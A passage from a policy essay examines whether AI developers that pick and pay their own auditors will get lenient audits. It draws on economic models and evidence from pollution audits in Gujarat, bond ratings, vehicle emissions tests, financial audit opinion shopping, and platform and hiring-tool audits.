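| Chance of a flaw despite a clean report | 4 ÷ 84, about 5% | 14 ÷ 94, about 15% |

Before any audit, the chance of a flaw is 20 per cent. A clean report from the strong auditor lowers it to about 5 per cent, but one from the weak auditor lowers it only to about 15 per cent. The weak auditor hasn't lied, but a hospital that hears only that the developer passed can't tell which auditor wrote the report.

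If developers know about their own flaws, a clean report from the weak auditor can indicate a higher than average chance of being flawed. Suppose that all 20 flawed developers hire the weak auditor, while the 80 sound ones, which would pass either audit, split evenly between the two. The weak auditor gives clean reports to 14 flawed developers and 40 sound ones. A developer with one of these reports has a 26 per cent chance of being flawed, compared with 20 per cent for developers overall.

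Brundage and colleagues found that assessors' contracts often keep their track records private, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell which auditors are weak. If outsiders could tell, they would treat hiring a weak auditor as a warning, and sound developers would pay for a strong one to stand out. In principle, this could correct the bias.

### Publishing the best of several opinions

Equally skilled, impartial auditors will still reach different results, because they ask different questions, use different tools and interview different staff. A developer can exploit this by consulting several auditors and publishing the result it likes best.

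For a second illustration, suppose that each auditor gives Larkfield a safety score equal to its true level of safety plus a random error. The errors are independent, follow a normal distribution and average zero. If Larkfield names one auditor in advance and publishes whatever score results, the score is right on average. If it publishes only the highest of several scores, the published score is too high on average by

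best of three: 0.85 standard deviations

best of five: 1.16 standard deviations

The standard deviation here measures how much honest auditors typically differ. If Larkfield's true safety is one standard deviation below the pass mark, a single auditor would pass it by mistake 16 per cent of the time. With three auditors, the chance that at least one passes it is 40 per cent, and with five it is 58 per cent.

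Larkfield gains less if the auditors tend to make the same mistakes, because picking the highest score exploits only the errors that differ between them. If half the variance in each score comes from an error that all the auditors share, the best of three is too high by 0.60 standard deviations on average. Larkfield also benefits only if it hides how many auditors it consulted, because a reader who knew there were three could subtract the expected inflation.

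Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) modelled this kind of shopping among credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay and usually charge that borrower, known as the issuer. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) summarises their model as one in which the agencies report their findings truthfully, but bias arises because the issuer chooses which ratings to publish and some investors don't allow for that choice. The issuer gains more from shopping when the agencies' information is noisier. If that carries over to AI, developers should gain most from shopping for adequacy assessments, where experts disagree most, and least for simple checks such as whether a form has a signature.

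The main practical obstacle is cost, since few developers would pay for five full audits. Bond issuers avoided this cost because they typically paid a rating agency only if they published its rating. An AI developer could do something similar by asking several firms for a short trial assessment or a detailed proposal, then hiring the one whose early view was most favorable. The public would see only that firm's audit and learn nothing about the other firms' views.

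### Putting pressure on the current auditor

Once a developer has hired an auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep the developer as a client. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, but an auditor can still expect to lose next year's contract if it writes a harsh report this year.

The auditor's incentive depends on four quantities. Let *V* be the value today of the fees it expects from this client in future years, and *p* the chance that a harsh report loses the client. Let *q* be the chance that someone later exposes a lenient report, and *L* what the auditor loses if that happens. An honest auditor keeps (1 − *p*)*V* on average. A lenient one keeps *V* but can expect to lose *qL*. Honesty therefore pays only if

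*qL* > *pV*

For a third illustration, suppose that the client pays $2 million a year and the auditor values each year's money at 0.9 times that of the year before. The future fees are then worth

*V* = $2 million × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = $18 million

If a harsh report has a 50 per cent chance of losing the client, it costs the auditor $9 million on average. If a lenient report has a 10 per cent chance of being exposed, the auditor is financially better off being honest only if exposure would cost it more than $90 million, which is 45 times the annual fee.

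An auditor has more to lose if it also sells the client other services. Suppose it makes another $6 million a year in profit from advising Larkfield on security, and Larkfield would cancel both contracts after a harsh report. *V* rises to $72 million, and exposure would have to cost the auditor more than $360 million. The audit fee hasn't changed, so a rule based only on the fee would miss most of the financial pressure on the auditor.

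The need for access to future models can bias even a non-profit auditor that charges nothing. Its researchers may value early access to the next model far more than a fee, because they can't do their work without it. Brundage and colleagues note that assessors depend on good relations with developers for this access and may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that could endanger it. A legal duty to be audited only partly removes this pressure, because the developer can still choose a different auditor next time.

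The auditor may not notice that this is affecting its judgment. Brundage and colleagues warn of "conscious or unconscious bias" towards results that please the client. Larkfield's assessor has to decide whether a model that fixed one stalled procedure would help a real amateur, and she could defend either answer. If her firm would lose its biggest client over one answer, she may find the arguments for the other more persuasive.

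The condition leaves out professional pride and conscience, and many auditors would be honest even when it was unprofitable. But developers can still gradually move their business away from those auditors. Suppose that developers leave auditors they are unhappy with, so that strict auditors lose half of their clients each year and lenient ones lose a tenth. Suppose also that every departing client picks its next auditor at random, with equal chances of a strict or a lenient one. The strict auditors end up with only one-sixth of the clients, even though no auditor has changed its standards and no developer has looked for a lenient replacement.

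### Competition between auditors

Competition among auditors could lower prices and reward better tests, but in most private verification schemes the developer hires the auditor, so auditors compete to please developers. Supporters of these schemes expect competition to improve the auditors. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, proposes a "competitive marketplace of licensed, expert-led organizations" in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*.

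In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) argues that competition would push IVOs towards laxity, since a developer that shops around will find a lenient one. Each lenient entrant also puts pressure on strict auditors. A harsh report is unlikely to lose the client if nobody offers an easier audit, but once somebody does, the chance of losing the client, *p*, rises for every auditor in the market.

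Bolton and colleagues make this argument more exact with a model. An issuer wants to sell an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. A rating agency announces its fee and then receives an imperfect private signal of the investment's quality. It proposes a rating, and the issuer decides whether to buy and publish it. Some investors understand the agency's incentives, while others, called "trusting" in the model, take the rating at face value. If the agency gave a good rating despite a bad signal and the investment defaults, investors discover this and ignore the agency from then on.

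No issuer pays for a bad rating, so the agency earns its fee only by offering a good one. After a bad signal, it inflates the rating whenever the fee exceeds the chance of default multiplied by the future profits it would lose. This is the condition above in the special case where a harsh report always loses the client and *V* is a single fee. When a larger share of investors is trusting, issuers will pay more for a good rating, which makes inflation more likely. The agency is also more likely to inflate ratings for large or repeat clients.

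In the model, two truthful agencies can serve the market worse than one, because the issuer has two chances to get a good rating and can leave the bad one unpublished. Trusting investors then buy too much, and the high price drives out sophisticated investors who would otherwise have bought some. Two truthful agencies are still better than a single agency that inflates its ratings, so a monopoly isn't always preferable.

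It also depends on enough investors being trusting, since an issuer gains nothing by hiding a rating if everyone draws the right conclusion from its absence. The same three economists had found in earlier work that competition makes banks less inclined to oversell their own products. That finding doesn't carry over to the ratings model, where an issuer may buy ratings from both agencies instead of choosing between them. A second agency reduces what each can charge for an inflated rating, but it probably also reduces the future business an agency would lose if investors caught it inflating ratings.

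Some organisations take AI audits on trust too, such as a hospital or government department that hears only that Larkfield passed. Doubting an audit also protects people less than doubting a bond rating does. An investor can refuse to buy the bond, but someone who distrusts the audit is just as exposed as anyone else to an epidemic that Larkfield's model helped to start.

In Bolton and colleagues' model of credit ratings, an agency that charges the same fee whatever the rating has no reason to inflate it, but the issuer can still suppress a rating it dislikes. They concede that repeated dealings between agency and issuer could bring back the incentive to inflate. Illinois's yearly audits could create the same incentive.

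### Why auditors may not invest in skill

Low-quality audits could persist even if developers had no say in who audited them. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models a market of 50 auditors and 50 AI companies in which good auditing costs more than it earns. In the main example, a high-quality auditor has a 60 per cent chance of catching an unsafe company. It makes one unit less profit than a low-quality auditor, which catches none. The government can't tell the two kinds of auditor apart, but the companies can, and they decide how safely to behave after seeing which kind they face.

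Companies that skip safety work develop faster and usually beat careful rivals to market, but they risk a disaster. Auditors and companies tend to copy whoever is doing better, and occasionally try something new. Bova focuses mainly on cases where society would prefer the companies to be safe but competition makes them unsafe unless a good auditor is watching.

In this model, paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch doesn't keep companies safe. Companies that face a high-quality auditor behave safely, so the auditor collects no bounty to cover its higher costs. It loses one unit, while a low-quality auditor breaks even. Auditors therefore stop investing in quality, and the companies become unsafe again. A larger bounty doesn't help, because a high-quality auditor would still have no unsafe companies to catch.

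Bova's alternative is to pay every auditor in advance and take the money back from any that miss unsafe behaviour they should have found. A high-quality auditor facing a company that responds to good auditing now earns the payment minus the one unit it spends on quality. A low-quality auditor earns nothing because it has to return the payment. Investing in quality pays off if the payment exceeds one unit. In the simulations, a payment of 1.2 was enough to get many auditors, though not all, to invest.

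This remedy depends on the government finding out what the auditor missed. If the government found out only after a catastrophe, it would take the money back too late to prevent the harm. The incentives also had less effect with about ten AI companies than with 50, and frontier AI laws cover a small group of companies.

The model assigns each developer an auditor, and the developer adapts to that auditor. If developers could choose, those that wanted to cut corners would presumably pick auditors that catch nothing, and good auditors would lose clients as well as money. But assigning auditors would not by itself make them good.

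### When reputation keeps auditors honest

Auditors have a serious reply, which is that nobody will pay for an opinion from a firm known to sell favorable ones. In *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley (2014) support this with a model in which reputation keeps credit ratings sound even though issuers pay for them. They accept that issuers can bias the published ratings by withholding some of those they buy, but argue that regulators' reliance on ratings probably did more to corrupt them than payment by issuers did.

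The argument that reputation keeps rating agencies honest is weaker for compulsory AI audits. A rating that nobody believes is worthless to the issuer, but an audit required by law is useful to the developer even if nobody believes it, because it satisfies the law. A lenient auditor could therefore lose the public's trust and still keep its clients, unless the government was willing to reject its reports or revoke its licence. Weil doubts that governments would police auditors well, since they turned to private verifiers partly because they lacked the expertise to judge AI systems themselves.

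Reputation works best when failures are frequent and easy to trace. Suppose an auditor certifies that Larkfield's filter can't easily be bypassed, and hobbyists bypass it within a week of release. The auditor looks incompetent, and anyone choosing an auditor next year will know it. Here *q* is high, so the prospect of losing even a modest amount of business could keep the auditor honest.

Reputation does much less to deter lenient audits when the risk is a rare catastrophe. In the earlier examples, the yearly chance of a catastrophe was one in 10,000. If only a catastrophe would expose a lenient report, *q* is at most 0.0001 a year, and only a loss of more than $90 billion would deter the auditor that stood to lose $9 million by being harsh, which is more than any audit firm has to lose. Near misses, whistleblowers and second checks by other auditors can all raise the chance of exposure,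 but they have to raise it about a thousandfold to bring the required loss back down to $90 million.

Even if investigators traced a disaster to one model, they might not be able to show that a competent auditor would have seen the danger. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can always tell after a default whether the rating agency lied, an assumption they call "somewhat extreme". An AI auditor could say that it used the best methods available at the time, and often this would be true. Exposure may also take years. An auditor that discounts each year by a tenth gives a loss ten years away only about a third of its full weight.

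#### A market with few clients

A small number of clients weakens reputation further. Suppose that exposure destroys an auditor completely, so that it loses the future fees of all its clients. If it has *n* clients of equal size, then *L* = *nV*, and the condition for honesty becomes

*n* > *p* ÷ *q*

The fee cancels out, so paying auditors more would not help. With *p* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.1, an auditor needs more than five clients before the fear of ruin outweighs the wish to keep one of them. An accounting firm with thousands of clients easily exceeds that number, but a specialist AI auditor might have three. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many existing assessors as small and vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they assess.

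Frenkel (2015), in *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation*, argues that a rating agency may also inflate ratings when the same few issuers keep coming back. The agency wants investors to think it credible, but it benefits if issuers privately think it lenient. An issuer that knows its product is poor learns from a good rating that the agency may be lenient, while investors see only the rating. Repeat business can make this private reputation so valuable that the agency inflates ratings to build it. Frontier developers would return to their auditors every year, and they know much more about their own models than the public does.

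The shortage of auditors may protect their independence for a while, because an auditor with a waiting list loses little when one client leaves. Brundage and colleagues report that assessors choose their projects partly by how risky the system is and how much they will learn. The protection would fade as new firms entered the market.

Income from outside frontier AI could also help keep an auditor honest. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) find in *Rating the raters* that a rating agency has less reason to be truthful when more of its business comes from rating complex products. By this reasoning, a large testing company with many other customers would be more likely to report truthfully than a specialist that depends on a few AI contracts. But the large company may know less about AI, and its other income helps only if it comes from customers unconnected to the developers it audits. Many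 frontier developers belong to or work closely with large technology groups, and a big professional firm may already sell them tax advice or security services.

#### Who notices a bad auditor

Reputation also depends on an audience that wants accuracy and can punish an auditor for failing to provide it. Weil thinks manufacturers can safely pay Underwriters Laboratories for its tests because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn. They want a strict test, so the manufacturer does too. Many of the people a frontier model might harm are not customers, so they cannot reward the developer for hiring a stricter auditor.

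Even an auditor that cares about its reputation may protect it by agreeing with everyone else. *Conformity and Competition in Financial Certification* (Mariano, 2007) models a certifier whose ability is uncertain and finds that it may ignore its private information and conform to what the public already believes. An auditor of frontier AI developers could easily face the same temptation. If it correctly reports that a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster this year, there is a 99 per cent chance that no disaster happens and it looks alarmist, while an auditor that reported no serious risk looks right.

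Mathis and colleagues show that a rating agency may report accurately while it builds a reputation, then exploit that reputation by collecting fees for inflated ratings. The first audits under the Illinois law will attract a lot of attention, so auditors will have strong reason to be careful with them. Strict reports in 2028 would therefore be weak evidence of how the same firms will behave once the public trusts them.

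## What happened where audited companies picked their auditors

Companies in other industries have chosen and paid their auditors for decades, long enough for researchers to measure how the auditors behaved. The strongest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Economists working with the pollution regulator there randomly picked about half of a group of industrial plants, changed the audit rules for those plants, and compared the auditors' reports with independent measurements.

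### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to hire and pay a private firm to audit them every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution control board. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to have technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the board strike off an auditor for an inaccurate report.

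Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, would have cost about 40,000. With fees that low, many auditors were presumably skipping measurements and inventing the results.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that began in 2009. It covered all 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed this kind of audit. The usual rules continued to apply to 240 of them. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

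- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees. This covered the cost of the work and left a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges back-checked 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days later and without warning.
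- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the usual rules, where auditors did not expect it. The usual auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit for particulate matter, the dust and soot from a plant's boiler, but the back-checks found 59 per cent of them above it. The auditors also reported that most plants were only just within the limit. An auditor inventing a reading has good reason to choose such a figure, because a very clean result might look suspicious.

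Auditors working under the new rules reported much more accurately, though not perfectly:

| | Usual rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Share of all readings that auditors wrongly put within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | about 0.09 |

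Audit firms were stricter when the plant had not chosen them and was not paying them, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues compared these firms' reports under each set and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new rules.

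#### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, a drop of that size is about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

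The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because most of the cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which had started far above it. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the board penalised violations. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70 per cent of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off a plant's utilities. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, the figure was below 10 per cent. An honest report was therefore likely to bring severe penalties only for the worst polluters.

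The size of the average reduction is less certain than the change in the auditors' reports. Part of the reduction comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the usual rules, and capping the highest 1 per cent of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings are genuine because the same plants had polluted heavily before.

#### Why the trial cannot say which change did the work

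Every plant in the reformed group got all the changes at once, because 473 plants were too few to test each change separately. Isolating the effect of back-checks, for example, would have required another group of plants that had back-checks but still chose their own auditors.

The parts probably depend on each other. A plant can bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody checks the auditor's work. If plants choose their auditors, each auditor still has a reason to be known as lenient, even with back-checks. Without checks, an auditor who is paid a higher fee can still invent the numbers.

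When auditors' pay began to depend on their accuracy, reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. Auditors who had recently had a client back-checked also became more accurate at plants under the usual rules, apparently because they realised that checks could happen there too. But neither comparison was randomised, so something else may have changed at the same time.

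The Gujarat trial is therefore good evidence for the package as a whole, but it does not show that back-checks would work if companies still chose their auditors.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the package cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. But the trial lasted only two years, and they warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

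### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

American rating agencies once earned their money from investors. Moody's started charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used this overlap to study corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave the same bond a higher rating than S&P did. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Comparing two ratings of the same bond rules out the possibility that bonds had become safer.

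S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a category, which lowered the interest rate on a typical bond by about 0.1 percentage points and saved its issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. The ratings rose only for bonds where S&P had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, probably through a larger fee, or where the issuer had more to gain from a better rating.

A higher rating may be accurate rather than inflated, because an issuer that hires an agency may also tell it more, including good news. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) found that when agencies paid by issuers were more optimistic, the companies they rated tended to earn higher profits later. These agencies also became better at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors, and predicted them sooner. Bonsall concludes that the higher ratings were more informative.

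Both studies found that ratings rose, but they explain the rise differently. The increase was concentrated among bonds with larger conflicts of interest, which looks like favouritism. But the issuers with the strongest reason to want a better rating may also have had the most private information to share, so Bonsall's explanation could account for some of the pattern.

Bonsall's result also suggests that cutting the commercial tie between auditor and client could make the client less forthcoming. This would matter a great deal in AI, where the developer holds nearly all the evidence. A law could reduce the problem by giving auditors a right to the information regardless of who pays them.

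Changing who pays can also create a new conflict of interest. Investors who already own a company's bonds may prefer a rating that supports the bonds' price. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises preliminary evidence that raters tend to favour their clients' positions, although scrutiny by sophisticated investors can counteract this. If insurers or business customers paid for AI audits, their interests could affect the results in a similar way.

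### Vehicle emissions tests under competition

Drivers in New York State must have their cars' emissions tested, and they can choose among thousands of private garages. The state fixes the price of the test, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. The test brings in only $11 or about $27, depending on the area, while a loyal customer may spend thousands of dollars on servicing and repairs. An auditor that also sells security advice to its clients has a similar incentive.

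*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other facilities from 2007 to 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after allowing for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Only about 7 per cent of cars failed, so an increase of 0.07 points meant that roughly one in every 100 failures became a pass. The first rival had about three times the average effect.

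Since nobody retested the cars, Bennett and colleagues had to infer leniency from the pass rates. Garages in busy areas might, for instance, be better at repairs. Several comparisons make such explanations less likely:

- Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department, did not pass more cars when they had more neighbours. They had no customers to lose.
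- Competition did not raise the pass rate for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.
- Garages in their first year of testing responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. Most of the garages that closed during the study had been testing for less than two years, so newcomers badly needed customers.

The most useful finding for AI is that competition did the most damage where inspectors had room to manipulate the result. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before the test, but this also resets several indicators that stay blank until someone has driven the car for a while. The rules allowed two blank indicators on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and only one on newer cars, so the trick was harder to use on the newer cars. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost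 no effect on that of the newer ones.

In 2010 New York State carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of inspection garages, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Competition still affected inspection results, although the effect might have been larger without this enforcement.

A stricter emissions limit does not necessarily solve the problem either. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that when a state tightened its standards, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Some owners may have repaired their cars in time, but such a sudden improvement suggests that inspectors helped many of the vehicles pass.

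### Shopping for audit opinions

One of the most damaging opinions a financial auditor can issue on a company's accounts is a going-concern warning, which expresses substantial doubt that the company will survive the near future. Managers can try to avoid the warning by replacing the auditor.

The accounting researcher Clive Lennox argued in 2000 that to tell whether a company gains by switching auditors, researchers should compare the new auditor's opinion with the one the old auditor would have given that year. American researchers had instead compared it with the old auditor's last opinion. The new opinion was generally no more favourable, so for years they thought that switching to get a better one was futile. Suppose a company had a clean opinion last year but is now in trouble. Its current auditor would issue a warning with a probability of 80 per cent, and another firm would do so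 with a probability of 50 per cent. If the company switches and still gets a warning, its opinion is worse than last year's, even though switching cut the risk of a warning by 30 percentage points.

Lennox used data on companies that kept their auditors as well as those that changed. He estimated what opinion each company would probably have received from its existing auditor and from a new one, then checked whether the difference predicted the company's decision to stay or switch. It did in the UK, where companies tended to switch when doing so improved their chances of a favourable opinion.

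*Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) applied the method to the United States, where companies must promptly disclose a change of auditor and any recent disagreements with the old one. Lennox estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17 per cent of auditor dismissals between 1996 and 1998. These dismissals came later in the reporting period than others, perhaps because managers waited to see what the current auditor would say or wanted to give the new one less time to find problems.

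An audit committee, a group of directors who oversee the audit on behalf of shareholders, is supposed to prevent this. Lennox found that committees were more likely to disapprove of a dismissal when shopping seemed to be the motive. But independent members were more likely to leave committees that disapproved, so companies lost some of the people most likely to object next time. Managers may have pushed these members out, or they may have resigned in protest.

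Later studies suggest that opinion shopping survived the American accounting reforms of 2002. Compliance Week's *SOX did not end audit opinion shopping, study says* described research on more than 11,000 distressed companies from 2004 to 2012. According to the American Accounting Association, which published the research, an estimated 57 per cent of the companies shopped for opinions. Of those, 16 per cent received a going-concern warning, compared with 28 per cent of the others. Shopping may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups may have differed in other ways.

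*Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (Chen, Francis and Hou, 2017) found that some American companies avoided going-concern warnings by moving to another office of the same audit firm. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found that companies in Spain shopped successfully for opinions between audit firms but not between individual partners.

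All of these estimates depend on a statistical model's prediction of an audit opinion that nobody wrote, and they do not establish managers' motives. A company may sincerely believe that its auditor has misunderstood the business, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some switches may have this kind of motive. An AI developer that replaced its auditor could make the same claim, which would sometimes be true.

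### Where reputation and liability helped

Some evidence from accounting supports the view that auditors have too much to lose by pleasing their clients. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) examined whether local offices of the five largest American accounting firms were more lenient with the clients that mattered most to their income. It found that the offices were, if anything, more cautious with large clients. A big client pays more, but its collapse also brings bigger lawsuits and more publicity, so in the earlier condition for honesty, *L* rises along with *V*.

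Clients can also care about the quality of an auditor's work. American accounting firms used to review one another's work. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, found that firms gained clients after a clean review and lost them after a critical one. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

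Losing its reputation can destroy an audit firm. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest, collapsed in 2002 after the scandal over its client Enron, an energy company that had hidden enormous debts. But the risk of collapse had not been enough to keep Andersen's work reliable. Duflo and colleagues similarly conclude from recent American history that a market with only a few large auditors gives those auditors better incentives but still needs a regulator.

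Concern for reputation also does less to restrain auditors at the lower end of the market. CFO magazine reported that, in the research on distressed companies, those that shopped for auditors tended to move to smaller firms with "weak" reputational capital. Audit firms and offices that took on many such clients also did poorer work for their other clients. The large firms' caution therefore protected the public only when a company could not find a less careful auditor.

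These findings give some reason to expect a large, well-known firm to resist pressure from an AI developer. They are less informative about a specialist with few clients, or about harms that are harder than a bankruptcy to trace to an auditor's mistake.

### Audits of online platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires audits much closer to those planned for AI. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor assesses whether the company met its duties under the Act and any commitments it made under related codes of conduct. For each duty, the conclusion can be positive, positive with comments or negative. A company that receives recommendations has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry them out, or why it will not.

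The companies published the first reports in late 2024. Large accounting firms did much of the work. EY audited Meta and Google, for example, and KPMG audited TikTok. X chose FTI Consulting, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, chose Holistic AI, a specialist in auditing algorithms.

Auditors reached negative conclusions on some duties, so the companies paying them did not always get a clean report. But the number of negative conclusions is a poor measure of how strict the auditors were, because the duties vary greatly in importance. A negative conclusion on any one duty makes the overall opinion negative, so an auditor could appear independent by criticising the wording of a platform's terms and conditions while accepting a weak assessment of how its recommendations affect children.

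The most important duties are the hardest to audit. A platform must assess the "systemic risks" of its service, such as harm to elections or to minors, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. An auditor can easily confirm that the assessment exists, but judging whether the measures were effective is harder and much closer to an adequacy assessment of an AI developer.

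Measuring leniency as the Gujarat researchers did would require a second team to audit the same duties over the same months. The European Commission enforces the Act against the largest platforms, and its investigations are a partial substitute for that second audit. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over the design of its paid verification badge, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to its data. Outsiders can compare such decisions with the auditor's conclusions on the same duties. But the decisions cover only the companies and duties that the Commission chose to investigate, so outsiders cannot use them to estimate how often auditors are too lenient in general.

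### Bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. Specialist firms, including Holistic AI, BABL AI and DCI Consulting, sell these audits.

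Unlike most AI audits, this one has an agreed measure. The auditor divides the selection rate for each sex and racial or ethnic group by the rate for the group that the tool selects most often. If the tool recommends 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women, women have an impact ratio of

0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.70 complies by publishing it. This removes one reason to look for a friendly auditor, since no employer can fail the audit. But publishing a low ratio could lead to a discrimination lawsuit, which gives employers a reason to avoid the audit.

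For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because each employer decides whether its software influences hiring enough to be covered. An outsider who finds no report therefore cannot tell whether the employer is ignoring the law or has no tool that it covers. The published results may also be better than is typical, since employers with poor results had the most to gain from deciding that the law did not apply to them.

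In *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, who said auditors faced unclear definitions and had trouble getting the data they needed. A software vendor often holds some of the data and the employer holds the rest.

The city's enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reported that the responsible city agency had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. This suggests that a government agency can miss as much as a friendly auditor if it lacks the time or expertise to look properly.

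### What carries over to AI developers

Auditors chosen by AI developers would probably be biased towards leniency too. Plants, bond issuers, drivers and company managers all had something to gain from a lenient result, and in each market at least some of the evidence suggests that they got one. AI developers have more at stake than any of these groups. But there is no reason to expect the bias to be as large as in Gujarat, with 29 per cent of findings false. The auditors there were doing cheap, routine work that hardly anyone read, while journalists and rival researchers will examine the first audits of frontier developers closely.

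At the New York garages, competition affected inspection results where the rules left inspectors some freedom, and slightly tightening the rules nearly eliminated the effect. This supports the earlier prediction that developers will gain most from a friendly auditor in adequacy assessments.

The remedy that worked in Gujarat is hardest to apply to tests of how a model behaves. Pollution has an agreed unit, a legal limit and a standard sampling method. If an auditor reports 140 milligrams of dust and a back-checker finds 300 ten days later, the auditor has to explain the difference. If one assessor finds that Larkfield's model answers 64 per cent of dangerous questions and another gets it to answer 81 per cent, both may have described their tests accurately. Paying assessors to agree with the back-checker could teach them only to copy its methods.

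Back-checks should work better for the factual parts of an AI audit. A second auditor can recompute a score from the test logs, confirm which version of the model the company tested, and ask the same employees whether they had the authority to delay a release. But Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. A back-checker who arrived ten days later might test a different system, so the developer would have to keep a copy of the one the first auditor examined.

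Another difference is that there are few large AI developers. In Gujarat, random assignment spread hundreds of plants across dozens of audit firms, so one lenient auditor had little effect on the whole. With five developers, a single bad assignment could leave a fifth of the industry with a weak audit. Back-checking one audit in five would mean checking only one developer a year. Rechecking a sample of the work within every audit would be better, and closer to what the colleges did with the pollution readings.

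The main failure of Local Law 144 was that New York employers could quietly decide it did not apply to them. AI laws can avoid this more easily. In Illinois, whether a developer needs an audit depends on its computing power and revenue. A company might still dispute the figures, but outsiders can identify the developers likely to be covered and notice if one is missing from the state's list.

Making audits more honest will not necessarily make developers safer. In Gujarat, the plants that cut their pollution were the ones that faced closure or the loss of their electricity once the regulator knew how much they polluted. The Illinois penalties are far too small to threaten a frontier developer in the same way.

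## How AI developers and outside evaluators work together now

No law in force yet requires audits of frontier developers, but several voluntarily let outsiders examine their models. Most of this work is evaluation rather than auditing, and the outsiders rarely learn how the company decides what to do about the results. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments use only public information and products that anyone can use. The best current practice reaches only the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

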